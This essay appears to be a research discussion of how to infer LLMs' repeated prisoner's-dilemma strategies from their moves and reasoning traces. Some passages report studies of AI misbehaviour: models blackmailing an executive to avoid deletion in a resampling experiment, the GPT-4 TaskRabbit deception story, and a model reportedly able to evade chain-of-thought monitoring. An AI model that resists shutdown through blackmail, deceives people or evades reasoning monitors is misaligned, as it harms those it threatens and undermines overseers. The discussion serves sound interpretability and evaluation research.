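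The corresponding case in a repeated game would be a model that writes "I am using tit-for-tat", notes that the opponent has just defected, and cooperates "to rebuild trust". Its move matches its decision, but the decision is to forgive the defection immediately, which tit-for-tat doesn't allow. A coder who labels the trace tit-for-tat because of the first sentence has recorded a rule that the model stated but didn't follow. Wang found an excellent match between decisions and moves, but that match doesn't show whether the label is correct.

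### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for gaps between what a model could infer from a game, what it reported and what it did. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-action games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a game in which one player has a hidden identity. They trained linear probes to read facts such as the opponent's strategy from the models' activations, and asked the models to state the same facts.

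The probes beat the verbal answers in four of five comparisons, so a model that describes its opponent badly may still have better information internally. That information also got worse over the course of the repeated games. The researchers compared each change in the decoded belief with the change prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, and the correlation between the two fell to less than half its starting value by round 10.

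Next, they compared the models' moves with the best reply to the decoded belief. If a model believes that the opponent plays A with probability *b*, the best reply is the action *x* with the highest value of

*b* × payoff(*x*, A) + (1 − *b*) × payoff(*x*, B).

Playing the best reply to the models' decoded beliefs would have earned more than their own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's own play covered only 34.4 percent of the distance from random choice to the best possible play, and the best reply to its decoded belief would have covered nearly all of the rest.

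It may be too strong to say that the model knows but doesn't act. In these games the opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities, so the relevant belief was little more than the share of rounds in which the opponent had played A. Sobotka and colleagues report that a simple predictor trained on the visible history nearly matched their probe on this question. The payoff gap is real, but it mostly shows that the models made poor use of a frequency they could have counted in the prompt.

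Unlike Das and Dube, the researchers then intervened on the model. They added the probe's direction to the activations to push the model toward a different belief about its opponent, and checked whether its moves became more like those it makes when that belief is true. This happened in around 70 percent of trials in the repeated games, compared with 50 percent by chance. The decoded belief therefore influences the move, but only weakly. The probe may capture only part of a richer internal representation.

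Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices far more, but did not reliably earn them more points. A model can respond strongly to a statement about its opponent and still choose badly, so a large effect from an edited trace isn't a sign of good reasoning.

The models also favored the letter A. They often chose the best reply with a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but the probability was much lower when it was labeled B. A model with this bias would look more cooperative in an experiment that labels cooperation A, and its rationale would probably be about trust or payoffs. Affonso's use of random letters guards against this.

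These results have limited relevance to long traces, because the main prompt for the repeated games asked for only the letter. They may also have little relevance to stronger models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in two-action games, though it reopened with three actions.

### Prediction without faithfulness

People who rely on traces can answer that they often want to predict a model's play, not explain its cause. A rationale could predict the play even if editing the rationale did not change it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. *Lie to Me* describes a similar distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can judge a model's behavior from its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful even if it omits a hint that influenced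 the answer.

This reply is fair if the claim is about prediction, but that claim needs its own test. The match between decision and move in poker isn't enough, because reading "I will defect" one line before a defection is hardly a forecast. A better test would give coders the traces without the final decision and ask them to predict moves in later rounds, especially after events that haven't happened yet. Their predictions would have to beat those of someone who saw only the moves, because a trace that describes tit-for-tat adds nothing if the moves already suggest that strategy.

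For many commercial models, this may be the only test of built-in reasoning that outsiders can run, because they can't edit reasoning that the company withholds. They can still edit a rationale that the model writes in its reply. Even if one model's traces predict its play, its successor's traces may do so less well. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could evade monitoring of its reasoning under adversarial conditions. The company's safety card, as quoted by Gizmodo, described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

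## When different strategies produce the same moves

If both players cooperate in every round, nobody can tell from the moves whether a model follows ALLC, TFT, GTFT, GRIM or WSLS. All five cooperate for as long as the partner does, so observing more rounds of mutual cooperation doesn't help. Strategies that produce the same moves against a given partner are observationally equivalent against that partner, even if they would play very differently against another.

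The five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated throughout the games of at least ten rounds, yet their answers about single rounds gave five different rules. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, GPT-4o played GRIM, Llama 3.3 70B played a version of GTFT that forgave 13 times in 50, Gemini 2.5 Pro played WSLS unreliably, and GPT-5 fell between WSLS and Forgiver. No one could have recovered any of these rules from the games alone.

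### Which histories separate which strategies

The table below shows each strategy's next move after four short histories. The column headings give the partner's moves, starting in round 1. GTFT forgives 10 percent of defections, as before.

| Strategy | C | D | D C | D D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | D | C | D |
| GTFT | C | D (90%) | C | D (90%) |
| GRIM | C | D | D | D |
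| WSLS | C | D | D | C |

The next table gives the shortest sequence of partner moves that separates each pair. The same sequences also work after any number of rounds of mutual cooperation.

| | TFT | GTFT | GRIM | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | D | D (90% of the time) | D | D |
| **TFT** | | D, many times | D C | D C or D D |
| **GTFT** | | | D C | D C |
| **GRIM** | | | | D D |

TFT and GTFT are the hardest pair to separate. GTFT forgives each defection with only a 10 percent chance, so it takes 29 defections to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it forgive at least once. GRIM and WSLS are also hard to separate because both keep defecting when the partner returns to cooperation. GRIM never resumes cooperating, and WSLS continues because defecting against a cooperator earns it 5 points a round. They differ only if the partner defects again while they are still defecting.

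A partner who plays D C D separates four of the five strategies in four rounds. ALLC plays C C C C, TFT plays C D C D, GRIM plays C D D D and WSLS plays C D D C. But Forgiver also plays C D C D, so an experimenter who thinks the model might be using it needs the partner to defect again in round 4. TFT then defects in round 5 and Forgiver cooperates. The choice of history therefore depends on the list of candidate strategies, as do the results of SFEM.

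### Tit-for-tat or grim trigger

Affonso used small differences in immediate forgiveness to separate models close to TFT from models consistent with GRIM, though neither rule allows any. Affonso argues that the higher rates, 4 to 9 percent, keep a single defection from locking players into mutual defection. Such forgiveness would make the models closer to GTFT than to TFT, and the rates are too low to have much effect in a ten-round game. If an opponent defected for nine rounds in a row, Claude Opus 4.6, which forgives 4.5 percent of the time, would have only about a one-in-three chance of cooperating even once.

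Resumption does separate TFT from GRIM, but Affonso's rate of cooperation after an opponent cooperates combines resumption with the continuation of mutual cooperation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the combined rate was 92.8 percent. Let *s* be the share of those rounds in which Claude had also cooperated in the round before, and assume that it always continued mutual cooperation. Then

0.928 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × resumption rate.

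If *s* is 0.928, the resumption rate is zero and Claude played like GRIM, but if *s* is 0.8, the rate is 64 percent, which is much closer to TFT.

Affonso has published the full data, so anyone can calculate the missing figure. The relevant cases are those in which the opponent defected, then cooperated in the next round while the model punished it. In the round after that, TFT always cooperates and GRIM never does. The count should leave out round ten, where the Gemini 3 models always defected, and any apologies for the model's own unprovoked defections.

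Many of Affonso's scripted opponents would provide few such cases. ALLC never defects, ALLD never cooperates, and TFT and GRIM defect only if the model defects first. The random opponent is more useful. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, a TFT player cooperates in 5.5 of ten rounds on average and a GRIM player in 2. But the TFT player gets only about two chances per game to resume cooperating, and the stronger models played each scripted opponent just once in each type of game.

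### Reporting every rule that fits

One response to ties is to report them. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,000 ten-round games, each between two copies of one of six models. This gave 24,000 records of one player's moves. For each round, a program looked up what ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS would have done after the previous outcome. A rule fit a record only if it matched all ten moves.

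The program then reports whether one rule fits, several fit or none does. If several fit, a classifier trained on simulated games ranks only those rules. If none fits, the classifier picks the rule the play most resembles. Han and colleagues keep the three groups separate and describe all the labels as resemblances.

Based on the counts reported for each label, about 23 percent of the records fitted one rule, 17 percent fitted several and 60 percent fitted none. The classifier labelled 2,277 records as tit-for-tat (TFT), but 94.6 percent of those fitted no rule, which leaves about 120 exact TFT matches in 24,000 records.

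When several strategies fit a record equally well, the full set of fitting strategies is better evidence than a single label. In nearly all of the roughly 4,200 tied records, the player cooperated in all ten rounds and its partner cooperated in at least the first nine. The classifier labeled almost all of these ALLC (always cooperate), though TFT (tit-for-tat) and WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) fit equally well. ALLC accounts for 47 percent of labels with the ties included and 30 percent without them.

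This list, like the one Huynh and colleagues used, leaves out GRIM, so some exact matches with WSLS may come from GRIM players. Some exact matches with TFT may also come from GRIM players, because GRIM and TFT play identically if the partner keeps defecting after its first defection.

Han and colleagues also measured how strongly players responded to their partner's last move (reciprocity) and to their own (persistence). Write CC, CD, DC and DD for the rates of cooperation after each outcome. Then

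reciprocity = (CC + DC − CD − DD) / 2

persistence = (CC + CD − DC − DD) / 2.

TFT scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence, while GRIM scores 0.5 on both. Persistence was larger than reciprocity for all five models in the main analysis, though only narrowly for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is weaker evidence against TFT than it seems, because pooling different kinds of episodes can produce the same result. If a model plays ALLC in half its episodes and ALLD in the other half, its pooled persistence is 1 and its reciprocity is 0. Such a mix may well explain the high persistence of Qwen3 235B. The prompts told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish, and Qwen cooperated 7 percent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 percent when told it was selfish.

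### Effects of payoffs and language

Han and colleagues mainly studied how changing the units of the payoffs affects play. They multiplied every payoff by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the game unchanged, so players who care only about the payoffs should play the same way at every scale, but all the models changed their play. The last two columns below show how often exactly one rule fitted, first at the two smallest scales and then at the other eight.

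| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation | One rule fits, scales up to 0.1 | One rule fits, scales from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | 32.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% and 49% | 72.1% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | 44.6% | 17.1% |

Grok's falling share is better explained by a shift from defection, which is easy to recognize, to cooperation, which several rules explain equally well. Han and colleagues instead interpret the falling shares as play that conforms less to the standard rules. At the largest scale, Grok's records missed the nearest rule by only 0.37 rounds on average. A record that fits no rule misses by at least one round, so at most 37 percent of the records fitted no rule. Another 15.5 percent fitted exactly one, so at least 47 percent must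 have fitted several, which nearly always means mutual cooperation.

The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. English produced the largest changes for four of the five main models. In English, Grok cooperated 14 percent of the time at the smallest scale and 100 percent at the largest. In Arabic, the cooperation rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the sixth model, changed by only 8 percentage points across all ten scales. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then asked the player to maximize a reward, so the wording may account for some of the differences between languages.

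At the two smallest scales, all five main models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues suspect that these two models took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators, which the study counts as defection.

### Creating an informative history

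An experimenter can separate TFT from GRIM by scripting a single defection followed by a return to cooperation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a result for GPT-4, a model from 2023. After one defection, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the other player went back to cooperating. This behavior rules out TFT but fits both GRIM and WSLS. A second scripted defection would have separated those two.

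Random opponents produce many different histories without a script. The models in *Nicer Than Humans* played 100-round games against opponents with different rates of defection. When conditions discouraged cooperation, the models cooperated at first and then mostly defected, a pattern the researchers compared to GRIM. But a random opponent ignores the model's moves, so the best reply is always to defect. A model that worked this out would look like GRIM even if it would readily resume cooperation with a more responsive partner.

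Experimenters can also add noise, as Cason and Mui did in their game with people. Occasionally reversing the model's own move creates histories that some strategies, such as ALLC, never reach by themselves.

Another design changes a scripted opponent's strategy partway through the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used this design to measure how many rounds players took to recover. The direction of the change determines which strategies can be told apart. A switch from constant cooperation to constant defection separates WSLS from TFT, but TFT and GRIM react identically. A switch from defection to cooperation separates TFT from GRIM, because TFT resumes cooperating one round later and GRIM never does.

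The results of this experiment are hard to use. Singh and colleagues say in their introduction that the models adapt more slowly than people, but they report 3.7 rounds for the best model and 5.4 for the ten human participants. They also write that people cooperated more after the switch, but they report rates of 62 percent for people and 67 percent for the model. The reported payoffs are impossible if they are points per round, because a player who cooperates 81 percent of the time can earn at most about 3.4 points a round under the stated payoffs, and the paper gives 4.25. "Recovery" is also a poor measure of adaptation if it means returning to the old rate of cooperation, since a player whose partner has started to defect every time should stop cooperating.

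The most direct method is to give the model the same history many times, as Pal and colleagues did with single rounds, and it also works with longer histories. In the six-round example, which fits both TFT and Forgiver, an experimenter could keep the first four rounds, change the opponent's move in round 4 to a defection, and ask for round 5 repeatedly. TFT would defect and Forgiver would cooperate. The opponent's defection would be the only invented move in the history, since the model's own moves would be unchanged.

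### Asking for the whole plan

Experimenters don't need informative histories if they ask players for a complete rule. Dal Bó and Fréchette did this with people in 2019. Their participants designed strategies that then played in their place, and having to design one barely changed how people played.

Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked GPT-4o for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told it to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and used three styles of prompt, collecting 25 strategies for each combination. GPT-4o wrote each strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. The identification problem is solved for the programs, because anyone can run one on any history and see what it does.

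Programs written under different instructions can play alike. With the simplest prompt, cooperative and neutral programs both earned 1.55 points a round against aggressive ones and almost exactly 3 against each other, so Willis and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o tends to cooperate even when asked to be neutral. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the experiment to newer models. For both of its Gemini models, the cooperative and neutral programs had the same cooperation rates to three decimal places against every type of opponent. The instruction to be aggressive also produced different play from different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs cooperated with one another 41 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini's.

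*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code. The model Kimi K2 first described its strategy in words, then programmed it. After each ten-round game, it could read the opponent's last program and rewrite its own.

The researchers also tested whether models could understand strategies written as code. For each of 239 existing programs, a model had to say whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. But the correct answer is "yes" for ALLC, TFT, GTFT, GRIM and WSLS, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell these strategies apart.

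In both experiments the programs made the moves, so the results don't show whether a written plan predicts what the same model does when it chooses round by round. It may not. Willis and colleagues asked for whole plans partly because models choosing one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Many of the written strategies included code to detect such patterns, so a model may write a better strategy than it plays. In Wang's poker study, Claude also sometimes departed from a rule it had stated correctly.

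Turning a strategy described in words into code can widen the gap between the program and how the model actually plays. "Forgive them once they have shown good faith" could mean cooperating after one cooperative move or after five, and the program has to use a specific number. The model may never choose one when it plays for itself.

A direct test is to run the program on histories such as D C and D D, then ask the model for its next move after the same histories in new conversations. The model should not see its plan in those conversations. If it does, the test measures how well it follows written instructions, which is easier than reproducing a plan it can't see.

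### Using a trace to choose the test

A trace can favor one strategy over another even when both produce the same moves. Suppose that after ten rounds of mutual cooperation TFT and GRIM are equally likely, and the model writes that it would never trust its opponent again after a defection. If GRIM players write this three times as often as TFT players, GRIM is now three times as likely as TFT.

Now suppose the experimenter adds a defection and a return to cooperation, and the model punishes the defection and then resumes cooperating. If players depart from their strategy in 10 percent of rounds, a TFT player resumes 90 percent of the time and a GRIM player 10 percent, so this observation favors TFT by nine to one. Because the trace favored GRIM by three to one, TFT is now three times as likely as GRIM, which reverses the conclusion drawn from the trace alone. The nine-to-one figure is also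 better founded, because researchers can estimate the 10 percent rate from moves, while the three-to-one figure for the trace is a guess.

A single trace can also point to the wrong strategy. In an illustration in Affonso's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates right after a defection, reasoning that cooperation benefits both players in the long run. This trace suggests ALLC or GTFT, but across all the cooperation games the same model rarely forgave a defection.

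Traces are more useful for suggesting what to test. A model might write that it will punish a defection for two rounds and then cooperate again. This is the T2 strategy, which isn't on Han and colleagues' list, so their method could not have identified it. Knowing the stated rule also helps in choosing a history to test it. If the partner defects in round 1 and cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, TFT returns to cooperation in round 3 and T2 in round 4, while GRIM and WSLS are still defecting in round 4.

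## What a single transcript can support

The single transcript in the six-round example shows that the model can retaliate, as it did in round 4, and resume cooperation, as it did in round 5. If players follow their strategies without mistakes, the model was not playing ALLC, ALLD, GRIM or WSLS. It also wrote "using tit-for-tat", which is a good reason to test whether it plays that strategy.

The transcript is almost useless for estimating how often the model resumes cooperation. The model had one opportunity to do so and did, and the standard 95 percent confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. The transcript also covers only a single defection after two rounds of mutual cooperation. The model might respond differently to a defection in round 1, or to a second defection.

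Claims about a model's lasting character need even more evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sum up the players in their tournaments based on the players' rationales. It compared Gemini to Henry Kissinger, OpenAI's agent to Woodrow Wilson and Claude to George H. W. Bush. Such comparisons imply predictions about games nobody has played, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had thousands of rationales to draw on rather than just one.

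### From likelihoods to probabilities

Players do make mistakes, so a move that breaks a rule makes the rule less probable without excluding it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(strategy | moves) = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all candidates).

With equal priors, a 10 percent error rate and likelihoods from the strategy frequency estimation method, the posterior probability of tit-for-tat is 81 percent. The next table shows how much that figure depends on these assumptions. The last column adds a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three.

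| Strategy | 10% errors | 20% errors | 10% errors, GTFT added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 81% | 64% | 52% |
| GTFT | not included | not included | 36% |
| ALLC | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| WSLS | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| GRIM | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| ALLD | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A higher error rate favors strategies that fit badly, because it makes their mismatches more probable. GTFT gets a large share because it differs from TFT in only one of the six rounds. In round 4 it defects with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1, or 0.63, while TFT defects with probability 0.9. One retaliation therefore favors TFT over GTFT by only 1.4 to 1, even though GTFT is quite forgiving.

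The list could easily be longer. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments included a program called Gradual, which answers the opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on, cooperating twice after each retaliation. It would have played exactly C C C D C C. Adding it to the list cuts TFT to 34 percent.

Equal priors may also give TFT too much weight. None of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested round by round played it. With the original five candidates and a 10 percent error rate, lowering TFT's prior from 20 percent to 5 percent gives it a posterior of 47 percent after the six rounds.

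### What the words "using tit-for-tat" add

The phrase is evidence for TFT to the extent that TFT players write it more often than other players who have made the same moves. In the last column of the table, the probability of TFT is 52 percent. If TFT players are twice as likely as the others to write the phrase, that probability rises to 68 percent, and if they are ten times as likely, it rises to 91 percent. If everyone who retaliates is equally likely to write it, the probability stays at 52 percent.

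The ratio could well be low, because models know the name "tit-for-tat" from their training text and a GTFT player that has decided to retaliate could use it too. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) gives an example of models using the name where it makes no sense. Ong had GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo play the opening round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs as years in prison. In a second version, Ong swapped the payoffs of the two moves, so that mutual "defection" gave each player one year and mutual "cooperation" gave each three. Both models chose "cooperate" in all 20 runs of both versions. In the reasoning Ong prints from the swapped version, both named tit-for-tat and explained that it starts by cooperating, although "cooperate" was now the move that exploits the partner.

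When Ong removed the name of the game and called the moves X and Y, GPT-4o, reasoning before it moved, chose the mutually beneficial move in 95 percent of runs with the normal payoffs and in all runs with the swapped ones. The model could evidently work out the payoffs, so the name of the game probably prompted the name of the strategy. The experiment covers only the opening moves of two models from 2024, and Ong prints one excerpt per model, so it doesn't show how often models use the phrase in this empty way.

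### One trace among many possible traces

A model given the same prompt again will usually write a different trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is therefore one draw from a distribution, and that researchers need to study the distribution to find out which sentences matter. The paper tests this on a scenario where the model is an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company will delete it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some traces end in blackmail, and many of those contain striking sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

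For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. At every sentence they kept the text before it and generated 100 new continuations. They then compared the outcomes that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* gives the probability of each outcome without the sentence and *q* the probability with it, the divergence is the sum over outcomes of

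*p* × ln(*p*/*q*).

It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Models often restate an idea after the sentence that expressed it is removed, which hides the effect of removing the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured resilience, the number of rounds of resampling until the idea stopped coming back. They resampled from the target sentence, looked for the closest match in the new text, and resampled again from there if the match was close enough. For their final measure of importance, they used only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

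Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect on the outcome, measured as a divergence, was between 0.001 and 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 is a shift of only about 4 percentage points. A reader with one transcript would probably have quoted the sentence about self-preservation as the motive, even though sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

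Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that self-preservation plays no part. The experiment removed sentences about survival, but the emails about the deletion stayed in the prompt throughout, so the threat remained.

The same method would work on a sentence about retaliation. Suppose that in round 4 of the six-round example the model writes "I should punish that defection", and that it defects in 90 of 100 continuations generated with that sentence in place. The experimenter then cuts the trace just before the sentence and generates another 100. The model brings up punishment again in 60 of them. It never mentions punishment in the other 40, but still defects in 34 of those, or 85 percent. The talk of punishment would then have made little difference, and the model would be retaliating for some other reason or out of habit.

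A large difference would be harder to interpret. A model that is going to cooperate has no reason to mention punishment, so discarding every continuation that mentions it leaves too many cooperative ones. This bias exaggerates the effect of a sentence, which makes the low score for self-preservation more convincing. But the bias may also explain part of the higher score for plans, since a trace that never plans blackmail is unlikely to end in it.

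Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten replacement sentences meant to discourage blackmail hardly changed how often it happened. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who writes "I will forgive this" into a trace and sees no change may therefore have learned only that text the model wouldn't have generated has little effect on it.

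Sometimes the influence is spread across a trace. In another experiment, the researchers took 40 traces in which a hint had pushed a model toward a wrong answer without the model mentioning it. They put increasingly long portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and the share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. A high chance of the game ending could likewise push a trace toward defection without any sentence that a reader could quote as the reason.

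Resampling from the middle of a trace also needs a comparison with fresh runs. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, looked for points in mathematical reasoning after which a model suddenly seemed able to solve the problem. Two small models worked on 89 problems each. Bulut compared continuations from those points with fresh attempts allowed the same total length, and classified only one of the 178 cases as depending on the earlier reasoning. In a game, if a model defects in 90 percent of continuations after a certain sentence, the experimenter needs to know whether it also defects in 90 percent of runs from the bare prompt. Small samples can't settle this because, as Bulut notes, an outcome with a true rate of one half occurs at least three times in four tries 31 percent of the time.

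### Rationale 1476

Payne and Alloui-Cros draw a causal conclusion from a single rationale, number 1476 in their data. It comes from the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Of the 146 coded Gemini rationales there that mentioned the horizon, it is the only one that led to cooperation. Gemini wrote that the match had an expected length of 4 rounds. The correct figure is 1.33, and 4 would be right for a 25 percent chance of ending. Gemini then recommended tit-for-tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", the usual textbook description.

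Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini would probably have defected without the error, so its reasoning must have shaped its move. The payoffs support the first claim, because cooperating with a GRIM partner earns more than defecting if the game lasts 4 rounds on average, but less if it lasts 1.33.

But they singled out this rationale because of its unusual outcome and then found an error in it. They don't report how many of the 145 rationales that led to defection contain the same error. If 30 of them do, the error can't by itself explain why this one ended differently.

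Running the same prompt many times would show how often the error occurs and how often cooperation follows it. The tournament nearly did this, because players have no history at the opening move, so Gemini should have received an identical prompt every time. The published totals imply that Gemini made 1,378 moves, of which about 1,030 were openings, and that it cooperated in about 30 of those openings. Payne and Alloui-Cros have published the rationales, so anyone can check them all for the error. Suppose it appears in 20 of the 30 cooperative openings and in 10 of the 1,000 others. Gemini would then have cooperated 67 percent of the time with the error and 1 percent without it.

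Even that wouldn't prove that the error caused the cooperation, because a model already inclined to cooperate might produce a number that suits the choice. A sharper test would cut the rationale just before the number and resample from there, so that some continuations give 4 rounds and others 1.33. Because the preceding text is the same, chance decides which number comes next. If the model cooperates far more often after writing 4, the number affects its choice. Any hidden reasoning must also stay the same, which outsiders can't ensure with Gemini, so an open-weight model would be a better subject.

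The rationale is poor evidence of Gemini's strategy, regardless of what caused the move. It describes tit-for-tat fully and accurately, so a coder would have good reason to label it that way. But Gemini never cooperated after the opening round in this tournament, even when tit-for-tat would have. Most games ended before a second round, so most of Gemini's opening plans were never tested.

### Choosing what to quote

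A reader can find almost anything in a large collection of traces. If models write a certain kind of passage in one of every 10,000 rationales on average, there is a 96 percent chance that it appears at least once in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 31,949. Quoting the passage proves that a model wrote it, but a reader who sees only the quotation can't tell whether such passages are rare or common.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this habit to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments but didn't work out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing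 it, and that Nim's signs had no sentence structure.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. One much-repeated story is that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a striking example also report how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances.

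By that standard, Payne and Alloui-Cros handled rationale 1476 fairly well, since they called it the only example in their coded sample and gave the counts. Other excerpts need similar context. Claude gave two rationales about a 10 percent chance of the game ending, one leading to defection and the other to cooperation, and quoting only one of them would give a misleading picture of Claude.

An excerpt's position in the trace also matters. The model that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied sometimes settled on the wrong identity for its opponent in tit-for-tat rounds. In those rounds it had nearly always named the right one earlier in the trace, so a quotation from the first half could credit it with a belief it had given up before it moved. An honest excerpt needs to include the end of the trace, or at least a description of how it ended.

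Readers can also fit the label to the moves without noticing. Suppose a model writes "they defected, so I will defect" and then defects. The sentence looks like a statement of TFT if the model returns to cooperation when its opponent does, and like the start of a grudge if it never returns. Either way, the reader has taken the label from the later moves, and the trace only appears to confirm it. Writing down the label before seeing those moves prevents this. Researchers can also decide in advance how to choose excerpts, for example by printing the first trace after a defection from each of ten randomly drawn episodes.

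### The case for reading single traces

Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers should still report examples, because they illustrate what a model can do and let readers judge possible harms for themselves. They also consider the objection that someone worried about the worst case needs only one example. They reply with the case of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. Nobody can tell from that one call whether the player is a cheat or made a mistake.

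A single transcript can refute a claim that a model never does something, even though it can't establish a tendency. If a company said that its model never retaliates, one properly recorded retaliation would refute the claim, whatever the reason for it.

Close reading also turns up ideas that researchers would not have known to count, such as Grim with Counting in Cooper and Kagel's team chats. Rationale 1476 suggests that Gemini cooperates in very short games when it gets the expected length wrong. Nobody would have thought to search 1,000 opening rationales for that error without first reading one that contained it.

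Summerfield and colleagues also concede that models change so quickly that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control. But repeating a prompt is one of the easier controls to run. In an afternoon, an experimenter can put a language model in the same situation a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which Terrace couldn't do with Nim.

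## How many episodes a strategy claim needs

A hundred repetitions of a ten-round game produce 1,000 moves but only 100 independent pieces of evidence, one per episode, if the model keeps no memory between episodes. Moves within an episode depend on each other. If two GRIM players meet and one defects by mistake in round 2, both will soon be defecting for the rest of the game, so a single accident determines most of the moves in that episode. Rounds in the same episode also share an opponent and, in some set-ups, the text the model wrote in earlier rounds.

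A game between two copies of a model is one episode, although it produces two records of moves. Han and colleagues analyzed 24,000 records from 12,000 games, in which each player's moves influenced the other's.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each episode has *m* rounds and the correlation between rounds of the same episode is ρ, then

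design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

The correlation is 0 if rounds in the same episode resemble each other no more than rounds from different episodes. It is 1 if a model makes the same move throughout each episode. For 100 episodes of ten rounds with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 rounds are equivalent to about 1,000/5.5 = 182 independent ones. If the model cooperated in 60 percent of rounds, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 percentage points, rather than the 3 points that 1,000 independent rounds would give.

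Lengthening episodes may add little information. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube ran 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent. If rounds within a game have a correlation of 0.5, those 1,500 rounds are equivalent to 97 independent ones, while 50 games of ten rounds would be equivalent to 91. Splitting the same 1,500 rounds into 150 games of ten would give the equivalent of 273. The correlation probably falls as rounds get further apart, so long games are likely to be somewhat better than this suggests, but new episodes are still a better use of additional rounds unless the claim is about late play.

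The value of 0.5 is only an example. Researchers should estimate the correlation from their own data, separately for each rate they report. For a forgiveness rate, *m* is the number of rounds per episode that follow a defection, since the other rounds don't enter the calculation.

### Resampling whole episodes

The bootstrap gives an interval without an estimate of ρ. With 100 episodes, the researcher draws 100 at random with replacement, so some episodes appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher includes all the rounds of each drawn episode, calculates the rate from this new sample, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

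Resampling whole episodes also accounts for the uneven number of useful rounds. The opponent may defect six times in one episode and never in another, and each resample reflects that variation. If the experiment used several opponents, the researcher should resample separately within each opponent's games to keep the mix of opponents the same.

The bootstrap fails when the behavior never occurred. If a model never forgave in 100 episodes, no resample will include forgiveness, and the interval will run from 0 to 0. The bootstrap is also unreliable with only a handful of episodes, because resamples of five games can only include what happened in those five.

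### Forgiveness in the rounds that can show it

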